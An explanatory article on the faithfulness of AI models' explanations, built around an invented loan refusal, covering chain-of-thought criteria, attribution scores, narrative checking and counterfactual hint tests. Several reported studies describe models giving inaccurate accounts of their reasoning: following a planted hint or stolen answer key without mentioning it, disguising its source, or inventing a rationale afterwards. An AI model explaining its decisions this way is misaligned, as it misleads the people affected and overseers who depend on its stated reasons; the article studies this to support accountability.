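# Can an explanation of an AI model's decision be trusted? Stated reasons, causal analysis and coherence scores

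## What it means for an explanation of a model's decision to be faithful

An explanation of an AI model's decision is an account of why and how the model produced a particular output. People want one when a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turns down a loan application or suggests a diagnosis. A language model will write reasons for nearly anything on request, but those reasons may not describe what happened. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what produced the decision.

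### How a language model reaches an answer

A language model's prompt is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model converts every token into a long list of numbers, which pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and other components process that information. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

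A chain of thought is step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Some models write one when the prompt asks for it, and developers train others, called reasoning models, to write a long one every time. Each new token depends on all the text so far, so the chain of thought can influence the answer. But the prompt is also part of that text, so it can influence the answer directly, without leaving any trace in the written steps.

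An explanation of a model's decision can draw on three kinds of material. Stated reasons are the factors listed in an account as grounds for the decision, whether the model wrote them before or after its answer. In a causal analysis, the analyst looks for what influenced the decision, either by changing the input, the written reasoning or the activations and observing the effect on the decision, or by drawing an attribution graph, a map of which internal features influenced which others. A coherence score measures how well the parts of an account fit together. It depends only on the text, so two accounts with the same wording get the same score regardless of what happened inside the network.

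### An invented loan refusal

In an invented case, a bank uses a language model to decide on loan applications. The model refuses one applicant, and its stated reason is that the applicant has spent only eight months in their current job. The file also contains the note "a colleague recommends declining", which the model's explanation doesn't mention. Over repeated runs on the same file, the model refuses the application with probability 0.80.

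The account is plausible, since eight months is a short time in a job and lenders do care about steady employment, but it would read the same in at least three cases. Job tenure alone could have influenced the decision, the note alone could have influenced it and job tenure been added as a respectable reason for the reader, or both could have influenced it and the account mentions only one. As a first approximation, a factor is a cause if changing it, with the rest of the file held fixed, would change the probability of refusal.

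American lenders must already give their actual reasons for refusing credit. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on notices of refusal, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender must disclose the principal reasons but need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If the colleague's note was a principal reason, a letter that names only job tenure breaks that rule, even if it sounds sensible. Such a case is plausible. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) added one sentence about religion to a loan application, and the model Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision without citing that sentence in its reasoning.

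### Plausible is not the same as faithful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that many researchers conflated plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, with faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, if engineers train an added component to justify a model's outputs, using justifications that humans wrote, it will learn to produce text that resembles human explanations, but nothing in the training requires that text to reflect how the model decided.

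In their example of the danger, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. They write that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. A clumsy one would at least make the judge suspicious.

Readers' ratings cannot show whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Even an expert's rating measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out grading explanations against the answers the model should have given. A wrong decision needs explaining as much as a right one, and grading against correct answers again favors explanations that match what people expect.

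An explanation can help people do better work without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, trust those answers more, and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

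They also warn against treating faithfulness as yes-or-no. An explanation approximates the process it describes and so loses something, and a determined critic can always find an input where the explanation doesn't match the process. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn". They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, or even a single input. Only the single input matters to the refused applicant, and a method may explain that refusal better or worse than its overall record suggests.

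Grading an explanation's faithfulness requires a definition of the model's "reasoning process", and the field had no agreed one. Jacovi and Goldberg found that the existing tests rested on three assumptions: that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason alike, that a model decides similar cases similarly if and only if its reasoning is similar, and that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. They left the merit of these assumptions for later discussion. The assumption of independence is doubtful even for the loan file. A short time in the job might count against the applicant only when a colleague has already advised against the loan, in which case the refusal can't be divided into separate shares for the two factors.

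### Four criteria

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that describes a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation. This is a simplified description that includes the parts of the computation that affected the output and correctly states how they relate to each other. A chain of thought therefore doesn't have to report every operation in the network, but it must meet four criteria: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness.

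An individual step in a model's reasoning is causally irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. In the loan case, one could edit the sentence about job tenure in the chain of thought to say that eight months is long enough, then let the model continue from there. If the model still refused as often as before, the sentence would appear not to have affected the decision.

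Causal dependence requires the conclusion to come from the reasoning. Barez and colleagues give the example of a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 centimetres, and therefore a perimeter of 30. If someone adds to the prompt the false statement that the sides add up to 32, the model may write out the usual steps and answer 32 without mentioning that statement. The explanation of the loan decision would fail in the same way if the colleague's note had determined the refusal and the remark about job tenure had no effect on it.

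A model can fail the first of these requirements and still meet the other. Barez and colleagues describe a solution in which the model wrongly calculates the hypotenuse as 16, then later adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides and gets the right perimeter. The written 16 did not affect the result, so the step lacks causal relevance. But finding the hypotenuse was still part of reaching the answer, so Barez and colleagues do not necessarily count the case as a failure of dependence.

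Completeness requires the reasoning to disclose every causally critical factor. The loan account is most likely to fail this requirement. Job tenure may well have contributed to the refusal, but if the note did too, a reader who relies on the account will wrongly expect a longer time in the job to remove the whole obstacle. Barez and colleagues do not require a chain of thought to match the internal computation piece by piece, because it can be informative without doing so.

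Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that completeness and faithfulness should be kept separate. A network's computation is distributed and a narrative is a sequence of words, so the narrative has to compress the computation and may leave something out for that reason. The distinction is fair, since naming one of two causes is different from inventing a cause. But it does little to help the applicant, because the missing note may be the one thing worth contesting.

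Soundness differs from the other three criteria in requiring the reasoning to meet proper standards, such as valid logic or compliance with the law. Suppose the model had misapplied the bank's rules, treated eight months as too short when the rules allow it, and refused for that reason. An account that set out the mistake would describe the decision correctly and still be unsound. Barez and colleagues write that soundness is "not a strict requirement" because a model can itself reason incorrectly, but shortly afterwards they call all four criteria jointly necessary.

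The two statements are hard to reconcile, but the text's revision history suggests which to follow. In a first version under the same title, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) required a faithful explanation to be "procedurally correct" as well as accurate about the decision process. The 2026 summary definition drops that phrase and requires only that an explanation identify all the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate. On that reading, whether the decision was sound is a separate question, to be judged after the explanation has shown how the decision was made. If faithfulness also required sound reasoning, an explanation would count as more faithful for hiding the model's mistakes, which are often what the reader most needs to see.

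### Why the text and the computation can differ

Faithful explanations are harder to give because a network can follow several pathways to an answer at once, while people write one step after another. In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) examined Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, while it reasoned about invented categories and the relations between them. They found several pathways to the answer running in parallel, some from the question and some from the chain of thought the model had just written. The attention heads that moved information along the relations between categories were in the first half of the network, and those that wrote the answer were in the second half. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes the result as a shortcut and a step-by-step procedure that operate at the same time and converge in the later layers.

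For example, a model asked for 24 ÷ 3 may write that it first looks at how many times 3 goes into 24. But according to Barez and colleagues, several attention heads may simultaneously recall the result as a memorised fact, place it in the multiplication table for 8 and compute the division. Different features also share the same activations, which makes them hard to separate. Barez and colleagues conclude that a single sequential narrative can capture at most one of these pathways.

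A written explanation can list several causes, so a faithful account of a loan refusal could read "short time in the job, and a colleague advised against the loan". But nothing in the way the model writes ensures that the list is complete. An explanation can be plausible when it gives only one cause, and other pathways in the model affect the answer whether or not the text mentions them.

Redundant pathways add a further difficulty, since blocking one of them need not change anything. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports such self-repair in language models and reduces it to a toy case. Let *u* be an input, and let *x* be an internal component that copies it, so that normally *x* = *u*. The output is

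*y* = *x* + *f*(*x*, *u*),

where *f* is a backup that equals 0 as long as *x* = *u*, and equals *u* otherwise. In an ordinary run the component supplies the whole output: *y* = *u* + 0 = *u*. Now a researcher knocks the component out by setting *x* to 0. For any *u* other than 0 the backup switches on, and *y* = 0 + *u* = *u*. The output has not moved. Anyone who judged by that alone would conclude that *x* contributed nothing, although in the undisturbed run it contributed everything.

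The loan decision could have the same structure. Suppose that a short job tenure and the note were each enough for a refusal. If either one is removed, the model still refuses, but the removed factor may have contributed to the original refusal. The rough test of a cause, changing one factor and checking whether the probability changes, can therefore miss a factor that contributed to the decision.

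The same doubt applies to causal relevance. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the square root of 144 and still answers 12 after someone deletes the written step "144 = 12 × 12". They count the step as causally irrelevant, but it may have mattered the first time, and the model may have had another way to reach 12 once the step was gone.

Much of this evidence comes from smaller models, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. Llama-2 7B dates from 2023 and is much smaller than current systems, which have also been trained differently. Barez and colleagues expect the mismatch to persist at every size because these models are all transformers, in which many components work at once. That inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a measurement on a large model would be. Even with this mismatch, a model may need its written steps to solve a hard problem,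 in which case the chain of thought is part of the computation.

### How much research takes the text at its word

Many researchers rely on the chain of thought as if it recorded the model's computation. To estimate how many, Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent preprints on chain of thought, dated from 30 April 2024 to 5 June 2025. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort excerpts from each paper into five levels, from no claim about interpretability to reliance on the written reasoning for safety or deployment. The level depended on which of the paper's claims would be false if chains of thought did not reflect the model's computation.

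The central claims of 21.7% of the papers would fail. Most of these papers (18.6% of the total) used the text in their method as an account of what the model computed, for instance to diagnose its errors. The other 3.1% based a safety or deployment argument on it. The share was 40% (14 of 35) among medical papers, 38% (14 of 37) among papers on autonomous robots, and 23% (3 of 13) among papers on law and finance. Barez and colleagues saw no decline over the period.

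These figures are rough. The team classified 100 of the papers by hand without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two sets of labels were within one level of each other for 80% of the papers. GPT-4o put ten papers in the top two levels that the human annotator did not, mostly because the annotator found no explicit claim about interpretability in them. If the sample resembled the full set, GPT-4o put about 22 of the 100 papers in those levels, so the annotator rejected nearly half of those placements. The 21.7% figure is probably too high, unless GPT-4o also missed many papers that belonged in those levels. The medical papers went through additional checks, some of them manual, but there were only 35 of them.

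### Whether the standard is too strict

Psychologists have long doubted the accuracy of people's explanations for their own decisions, though others usually accept them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was of the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often report whatever seems a plausible cause of their behaviour, though they admitted that some passers-by may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish.

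Later evidence is more favorable to human self-knowledge. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between rental homes or between films, and then to say how much each feature had influenced their choices. On average, the weights people reported matched the weights inferred from their choices, fairly closely for films and very closely for homes.

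A loan officer's reasons may also be a story put together afterwards, but Barez and colleagues give three arguments for holding a model to a higher standard. First, in critical fields, others can check a person's reasons against direct evidence such as official documents, while people often use a chain of thought without any such check. Second, humans do not normally undergo training that separates what they think from what they say, whereas developers can, on purpose or by accident, train a model so that an objective is present in its activations but absent from its text. Third, law and morality forbid arbitrary inspection of a person's thoughts but allow inspection of a model's activations, so making the text match the computation is a feasible technical goal.

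The reply about cross-examination supports checking a model's account in practice, as one would check a loan officer's, but it loses its force against a bank that already does so. The argument from inspection is good in principle, but the tools do not yet fully support it, since the same authors report that the most detailed methods scale poorly. The argument from training is the strongest reply to the objection, because if training can shape what a model leaves out of its text, then long experience of judging human reasons is a poor guide to judging a model's.

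Some researchers make the milder claim that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. A doctor can check a diagnosis against the textbook reasons a model offers, even if the model copied the answer from similar cases in its training data. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this benefit but warn that such explanations may lead people to over-trust the model and may hide systematic errors. In the bank example, the stated reason of eight months in the job lets a reviewer decide whether a refusal would be defensible, but not find out whether the model turns people down on a colleague's word.

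## Producing an account of a decision

The bank in the loan case can get an account of the refusal in three ways. It can keep the reasoning the model wrote before its answer, if the developer lets customers see it. It can ask the model for its reasons afterwards, which takes only another prompt. Or it can run the model on altered versions of the file to measure how much each item contributed, then have a language model turn the measurements into a narrative.

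### Keeping the written reasoning

A reasoning model's chain of thought, which developers often call its "thinking", can mention factors that the visible answer leaves out, such as the colleague's note. The chain of thought can also be incomplete, because the prompt can influence the answer directly.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two texts in 12 reasoning models with publicly downloadable weights to find out how much the visible answer leaves out. The models answered 498 multiple-choice exam questions with misleading hints in the prompt. One kind of hint cited a professor's opinion, and another gave an answer supposedly taken from the answer key without authorization. Young kept the 10,506 responses in which a model chose the wrong option the hint favored, then searched both texts for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

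| Where such words appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

In about two-thirds of these cases, the answer did not mention the hint, and in roughly one in eight, neither the answer nor the thinking did. The share of cases in which only the thinking mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, and it also varied by type of hint. Responses that followed the professor mentioned this in both the thinking and the answer 58.8% of the time, whereas 62.7% of those that followed the supposedly stolen answer key mentioned it only in the thinking.

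Young also read more than 60 of the cases. In most of those where the hint disappeared, the visible answer was a single letter. Such an answer gives no reasons, so it is a poor guide to what a model would write in a refusal letter. A few answers gave reasons but disguised the source. In one, Step-3.5-Flash referred to the supposedly stolen key as "the given information".

Two problems make the percentages less certain. Some of the search words, such as "pattern", "source" and "consistent", are common in ordinary reasoning, so a thinking text of several thousand tokens is more likely than a short answer to contain one by accident. Young also counted every wrong answer that matched the hint, including any that the model would have given without it. But some of the thinking texts clearly show the model using the hint. In one, Step-3.5-Flash worked out the correct answer to an anatomy question,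 noted that the answer key had a different one, and decided to go with the key, but its visible answer was only "C".

### Who can read the reasoning

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its whole chain of thought. These models include the DeepSeek and Alibaba models in Young's study and OpenAI's gpt-oss family. OpenAI's hosted models do not offer the raw text, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

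The largest American developers show customers at most a summary of a hosted model's reasoning. In November 2026 no setting in Anthropic's programming interface returned the raw chain of thought, according to the company's developer page *Thinking*. A different model writes the summary, and Anthropic's newer models omit it unless the customer requests it. OpenAI's interface does not return the reasoning text either, according to its developer documentation, but customers can get summaries, as the company announced in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025). Google provides "thought summaries", which Google's *Gemini thinking* defines as summarized versions of the raw thoughts.

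Anthropic cites the prevention of misuse as a reason for withholding raw reasoning. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons when it introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison, a software developer, took this to mean stopping rivals from training on the text. He called the policy a big step backwards for anyone who needs to know how a model handled a prompt. VentureBeat reported in *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* that developers raised a similar complaint when Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries. A Google product manager replied that the change was "purely cosmetic". It may not have affected the model's performance, but it removed evidence that an investigator could have used.

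A summary can omit anything the summarizing model treats as minor. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but if a chain of thought of several thousand tokens mentions the colleague's note once, a competent summary might leave it out, and the bank could not tell. The summary may also omit abandoned attempts, expressions of doubt and the exact wording that a search like Young's depends on.

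A summary also can't be used for experiments on the reasoning, because the model that did the thinking never receives it. A tester who wants to change one step and let the model continue from there needs the original reasoning. Where Anthropic's interface returns an empty thinking block, a customer can type text into it and send it back, but the server ignores that text and restores the original reasoning from an encrypted copy. Some requests produce no summary at all. According to a reply describing OpenAI's internal position in the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, this was known behavior in the older o3 models, particularly when a request included tools.

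### Asking for reasons afterwards

A bank that can't see the model's reasoning can still ask it why it refused the loan. The model processes the file, its earlier answer and the new question, and writes a reply. The reply could mention something the first answer left out, since the whole file is still in the prompt and some of the computation that led to the refusal may happen again. But the refusal is now part of the text, and the model is asked to explain it. The request would be the same if an employee had typed in the refusal.

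Training may favor respectable reasons. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that learn from explanations written by people. People explaining refused loans presumably mention employment history more often than a colleague's opinion. Even on simple arithmetic, a model may describe the schoolbook method of carrying the one when it used a different procedure.

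In one of Young's cases, DeepSeek-R1 justified its answer with an invented reason. The question was about patients with diabetes, and the hint favored the option that they are less likely to get mineral deposits on a catheter. The model's thinking included the point that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported a different option, but the model chose the hinted one. The visible answer contained a new argument, absent from the thinking, that diabetes makes urine more dilute and so reduces the minerals that form deposits. A reader would have to know some medicine to doubt this argument, and even if it were medically sound, it would not have been the reason for the choice.

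When asked to explain a decision, the model may no longer have its earlier reasoning available. OpenAI tells developers using gpt-oss to drop the thinking from earlier turns once the model has given a final answer. The company's hosted models did the same by default until GPT-5.6, which keeps available reasoning from earlier turns. If the earlier reasoning is in the prompt, the model can report on what it wrote; otherwise it has to construct an explanation from the file and the refusal. A bank that asks for reasons afterwards should therefore record which setting it used. Some recent Anthropic models may also refuse a question worded to draw their internal reasoning into the reply.

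### Attribution scores

The third way starts from measurements instead of the model's own words. An attribution score measures how much one feature of the input contributed to the output. Many of these scores are based on the Shapley value, which is used in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players. To compute it, one adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

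Suppose the bank runs its model on four versions of the file. They differ in whether the job tenure is the original eight months or ten years, and whether the note is kept or deleted.

| Time in current job | Colleague's note | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | Absent | 0.20 |
| Eight months | Absent | 0.30 |
| Ten years | Present | 0.50 |
| Eight months | Present | 0.80 |

If the short tenure comes first, it raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.30. If it comes after the note, it raises it from 0.50 to 0.80. Its Shapley value is the average of the two increases, and the note's follows in the same way:

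tenure: ½ × [(0.30 − 0.20) + (0.80 − 0.50)] = 0.20

note: ½ × [(0.50 − 0.20) + (0.80 − 0.30)] = 0.40

The values add up to 0.60, the whole difference between the first file and the last. By this measure the note contributed twice as much as job tenure, although the model's explanation mentioned only job tenure.

Shapley values can also reveal a cause that removing one factor at a time would miss. If either factor alone could raise the probability from 0.20 to 0.80, each would get a score of ½ × (0.60 + 0) = 0.30, because each has its full effect when added first and none when added second.

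This method doesn't require the written reasoning or access to the model's internals, but it does require running the model many times. A file with two features has four versions and a file with ten has 1,024, so programs usually estimate the values or use shortcuts that suit a particular kind of model. SHAP is a widely used tool for this. If the file is ordinary prose, someone also has to decide what counts as a feature, such as a word, a sentence or a whole document.

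### From a list of scores to a narrative

Few applicants could do much with a table of scores. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) illustrates the problem with a 22-year-old who applied to borrow 3,632 euros and was rated a good risk by a model. A plain description lists the features in order, each with its score. The paper's narrative version begins with the size of the loan, which counted against the applicant, and then explains how the applicant's youth and smaller factors outweighed it.

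They propose four properties that separate such a narrative from a list. A narrative has a continuous structure, with a beginning, middle and end and connecting words that relate the parts. It identifies causes and effects. It is fluent, without the repetitive phrasing of a list, and its vocabulary is varied, with active verbs for what each feature did. Adding these properties to a prompt as rules made one system's output more like a narrative but hardly changed another's, whose prompt already asked for one. Cedro and Martens measured this automatically, using word counts and how predictable the text was, and did not test the narratives on readers.

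Of the four rules, only the one about cause and effect concerns substance, and the SHAP scores don't provide enough information to satisfy it fully. In the example narrative, the model "starts by looking at" the credit amount and then turns to the other features. But the model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it doesn't use the features in that order. SHAP scores also don't show why a feature mattered or how it affected the others, so the language model has to supply those connections itself.

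A written account can get basic facts wrong. Cedro and Martens gave the same scores for this applicant to several systems. Of the five listed features, only the credit amount pushed toward a bad rating, while the applicant's age and rented home pushed toward a good one. One version of Explingo wrote that the applicant's youth had raised the risk. Another version got the effect of age right but wrote that renting had raised the risk. XAIstories, which scored among the highest for narrative quality, treated the large credit amount as a point in the applicant's favor and suggested it might signal confidence in repayment. All three accounts are easy to read, but none is reliable enough to send to the applicant.

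### Checking the narrative against the scores

Such errors are easy to detect by comparing the narrative with the scores. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) automated the comparison with a group of language-model agents, each with its own task. The study trained random forests on five datasets about exam results, football awards, credit, diabetes and strokes, and took 20 cases from each.

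The narrator writes the account. Its prompt contains the prediction and a table with each feature's SHAP score, its value and the average value in the data. The narrator must explain the four most important features in at most ten sentences.

The evaluator then uses a language model to extract three claims about each feature from the narrative: its rank in importance, its sign (whether it counted for or against the outcome) and its value, if the text gives a number. An ordinary program compares these claims with the table and lists the mismatches. If the loan narrative called job tenure the main factor, the evaluator would report an error in rank, because the note has the higher score. The evaluator always accepts vague amounts such as "many".

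The narrator rewrites the text using this feedback, and the evaluator checks it again. He and Martens also tried two optional agents. A critic looks up the correct entries and sends the narrator instructions for changes, while a coherence agent looks for abrupt transitions and illogical passages and proposes edits. Without the coherence agent, the process ends when the evaluator finds no more errors or after a set number of rounds.

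To leave room for improvement, He and Martens started from the worst of four batches of narratives by an older DeepSeek model. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both narrator and evaluator, they found errors in 30 of the 100 narratives at the start, 6 after one rewrite and 3 after two. Rank accuracy rose from 90.5% to 99.0%, and sign accuracy from 95.8% to 100%. Claude did best without a critic, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp left 14 faulty narratives without one and 5 with one. The critic helped DeepSeek mostly because the evaluator reports that something is wrong without giving the correct entry.

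The coherence agent made the accounts less accurate. With it, 28 of Claude's narratives were still faulty after two rewrites, and rank accuracy had fallen to 86.0%. In one credit case, the agent suggested moving an unfavorable factor behind all the favorable ones to make the text flow better, although the order was meant to show importance. The comparison is a little unfair to this agent, because in these runs even correct narratives went through every round and could pick up new errors. Still, coherence and accuracy can conflict, because the order that reads best may not match the order of the scores.

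Some of the remaining mistakes occurred because the narrator relied on common sense instead of the scores. In one exam case, a lack of family support had raised the predicted chance of passing, but the narrator wrote that it had lowered the chance. A surprising score may be the most important part of an account, and it is also the score that a language model is most likely to misreport.

The evaluator made mistakes too, especially when a narrative used words like "slightly" and "minor" for several features and left their order unclear. A majority vote among evaluators built on five different models reduced Claude's faulty narratives from 3 to 1. He and Martens concentrated on false alarms and did not count the errors that evaluators missed, because an earlier study had found none, so the true number of faulty narratives could be higher than reported.

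### What the check does not cover

He and Martens call their measure faithfulness, but they assume that the SHAP scores are themselves faithful to the model. The check therefore shows only that a narrative is faithful to the scores, and it covers only rank, sign and value. One of the football narratives that passed attributed a team's 22 fouls to poor discipline, which nothing in the table supports.

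The scores can mislead even when the arithmetic is right. A second bank's model might give refusal probabilities of 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 for the same four files. In this model, job tenure adds 0.20 with or without the note, and the note adds 0.40 regardless of tenure. These scores match the first bank's, so the same narrative would pass the check for both. But with ten years in the job, the first bank's applicant would face a refusal probability of 0.50, and the second bank's 0.60. The scores don't show this difference because the two factors reinforce each other in the first bank's model, and the Shapley value splits that joint effect equally between them.

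The scores also depend on what the analyst replaces a feature with. The bank deleted the colleague's note. If it had instead replaced the note with one recommending approval, the original note would probably have scored higher, even though the model and its original decision would be the same. A narrative that gives a score without saying what replaced the feature leaves out information needed to interpret the score.

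Jacovi and colleagues describe what else a reader needs to understand a decision. In their scheme, something in the context causes a system to represent the situation in a certain way, and this representation leads to the outcome. A complete explanatory narrative covers the cause, the representation and the outcome, along with a contrast case showing what would have happened if the cause had been different. It also separately identifies any external causes that affected the outcome but not the representation.

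Their example is a self-driving car that crashes into a wall after driving at 50 km/h in a 20 km/h zone. The speed sign and some debris on the camera are causes in the context, because the car's software represented the sign as a limit of 50 and would have driven at 20 with a clean camera. A hidden bump that threw the car off the road is an external cause, since it had nothing to do with how the software read the sign.

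Readers tend to fill in whatever an explanation leaves out, and may do so wrongly. Attribution scores identify causes but not how the model represented them. Written rationales describe how the model supposedly represented the case, but don't establish what in the input led to that representation. Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if further cases don't contradict the reader's understanding. They don't require it to be faithful, so a false narrative could count as successful until someone tries a case that contradicts it.

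For the loan, the four files provide causes and contrast cases. The refusal probability would have been 0.50 after ten years in the job and 0.30 without the note. The random choice of the next token is also an external cause, because the model approves the same file in one run out of five. But the runs don't show how the model interpreted the eight months. A few more months might be enough if it treated the applicant as still on probation, but the applicant might need several years if it took a recent job change as a sign of unreliability. The bank could learn more by running the file again with fifteen months instead of eight. Jacovi and colleagues recommend letting readers test their understanding in this way.

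## Testing whether the stated reasons changed the decision

The model gave the applicant's eight months in the job as its reason for refusing the loan. When the bank reruns the file with fifteen months instead, the probability of refusal falls from 0.80 to 0.74. When the bank restores the eight months and removes the colleague's note, which the model did not mention, the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.30. The note therefore affected the decision much more than the stated reason did.

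### Changing one factor at a time

Each altered file is a counterfactual input, a copy of the original with one factor changed. The tester lists the factors the explanation cites, then adds others that might have mattered. For the loan, these could include the colleague's note, the size of the loan, the applicant's address and the wording of the bank's instructions. For each factor tested, the tester runs the model many times on both the original and the altered file and compares how often it refuses the loan. The model must generate its reasoning again in every run, because the change might affect that reasoning, and reusing the old text would prevent this.

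The weak point of the procedure is the list of omitted factors, because testers can measure only the factors they think of, and a misleading explanation doesn't help them think of the others.

As with attribution scores, the size of an effect depends on the change the tester makes. Ten years in the job would have lowered the refusal probability to 0.50, so the stated reason did affect the decision. But an applicant who reads "only eight months" and reapplies seven months later will still be turned down about three times in four. A tester should pick changes that a reader of the explanation would have in mind. Changing the suspected factors together is also useful, in case each is enough on its own to cause a refusal.

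In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the whole procedure. In their system, CHIVE, one language model looks through another's responses for odd behavior, then runs 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause. Each experiment edits the prompt and usually compares 30 responses before and after. An investigation costs one or two dollars.

In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B explained a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the code returns 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the two parameters a and b, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, so the cause was that the names suggested a range. The bank could run a similar test by adding a harmless note, such as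 one recording the date the file arrived. If that left the refusal rate at 0.30, then the colleague's advice was responsible and not the mere presence of a note.

Some edits are poor evidence even when they change the model's behavior. An edit may alter several things at once, or the behavior may be so unstable that any rewording shifts it, as when a trivial change to the prompt changes the name of a story's heroine from Sarah to Anna. Karvonen and colleagues filter out such cases. They also score only the measured outcomes and don't treat CHIVE's written explanations as correct, because these are interpretations of the experiments and many probably miss important causes.

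### How many runs are enough

The model's answers vary from run to run, so a small difference between two versions may be chance. A standard formula gives the number of runs needed for each version. With refusal probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, it is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the false-alarm rate to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For comparing fifteen months with eight, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1924) / 0.0036, or about 770.

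| Change to the file | Refusal probability | Drop from 0.80 | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note removed | 0.30 | 0.50 | 12 |
| Ten years in the job | 0.50 | 0.30 | 36 |
| Fifteen months in the job | 0.74 | 0.06 | 770 |

The formula is rough for small samples, so 20 or 30 runs would be safer than 12 for testing the note. The bank would learn almost nothing about the effect of the fifteen months from 30 runs of each file, because it should expect about 24 refusals with the original and 22 with the altered one, and chance alone often produces a gap of two.

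Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing a behavior only if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moves by 15 or less. By those rules, the note just qualifies as a cause, the fifteen months have no effect, and the ten years fall between the two thresholds. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a study of hints in three small reasoning models, took 500 samples per condition for two of the models and 200 for the third. At the loan's probabilities, 500 runs would detect a difference of 0.06 about 60% of the time, and 200 runs about 30%.

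A bank that tests many factors also needs a stricter significance threshold. If ten factors have no effect and the bank tests each at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look like a cause.

### Planting a hint

With a real file, the tester has to guess which factor the model's explanation left out. In a hint test, the tester doesn't have to guess, because they add the factor themselves. They ask the model a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The score is the share of those cases in which the chain of thought mentions the hint. The colleague's note is much like a hint, except that it was already in the file.

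The method goes back to Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), who added biasing features to prompts in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that these features systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models' written reasoning did not mention them.

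Those models wrote out their steps because the prompt asked them to. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models. Their hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer hidden in invented metadata, and a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the answer. Anthropic, where the study was done, reports that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For the group of hints that included unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

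The chains of thought that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Some of the longer chains contained arguments for the hinted answer. The models also mentioned the hint less often on harder questions. Anthropic cautions that the scenarios were contrived, the questions were multiple choice, and none was hard enough to force the models to use their written reasoning.

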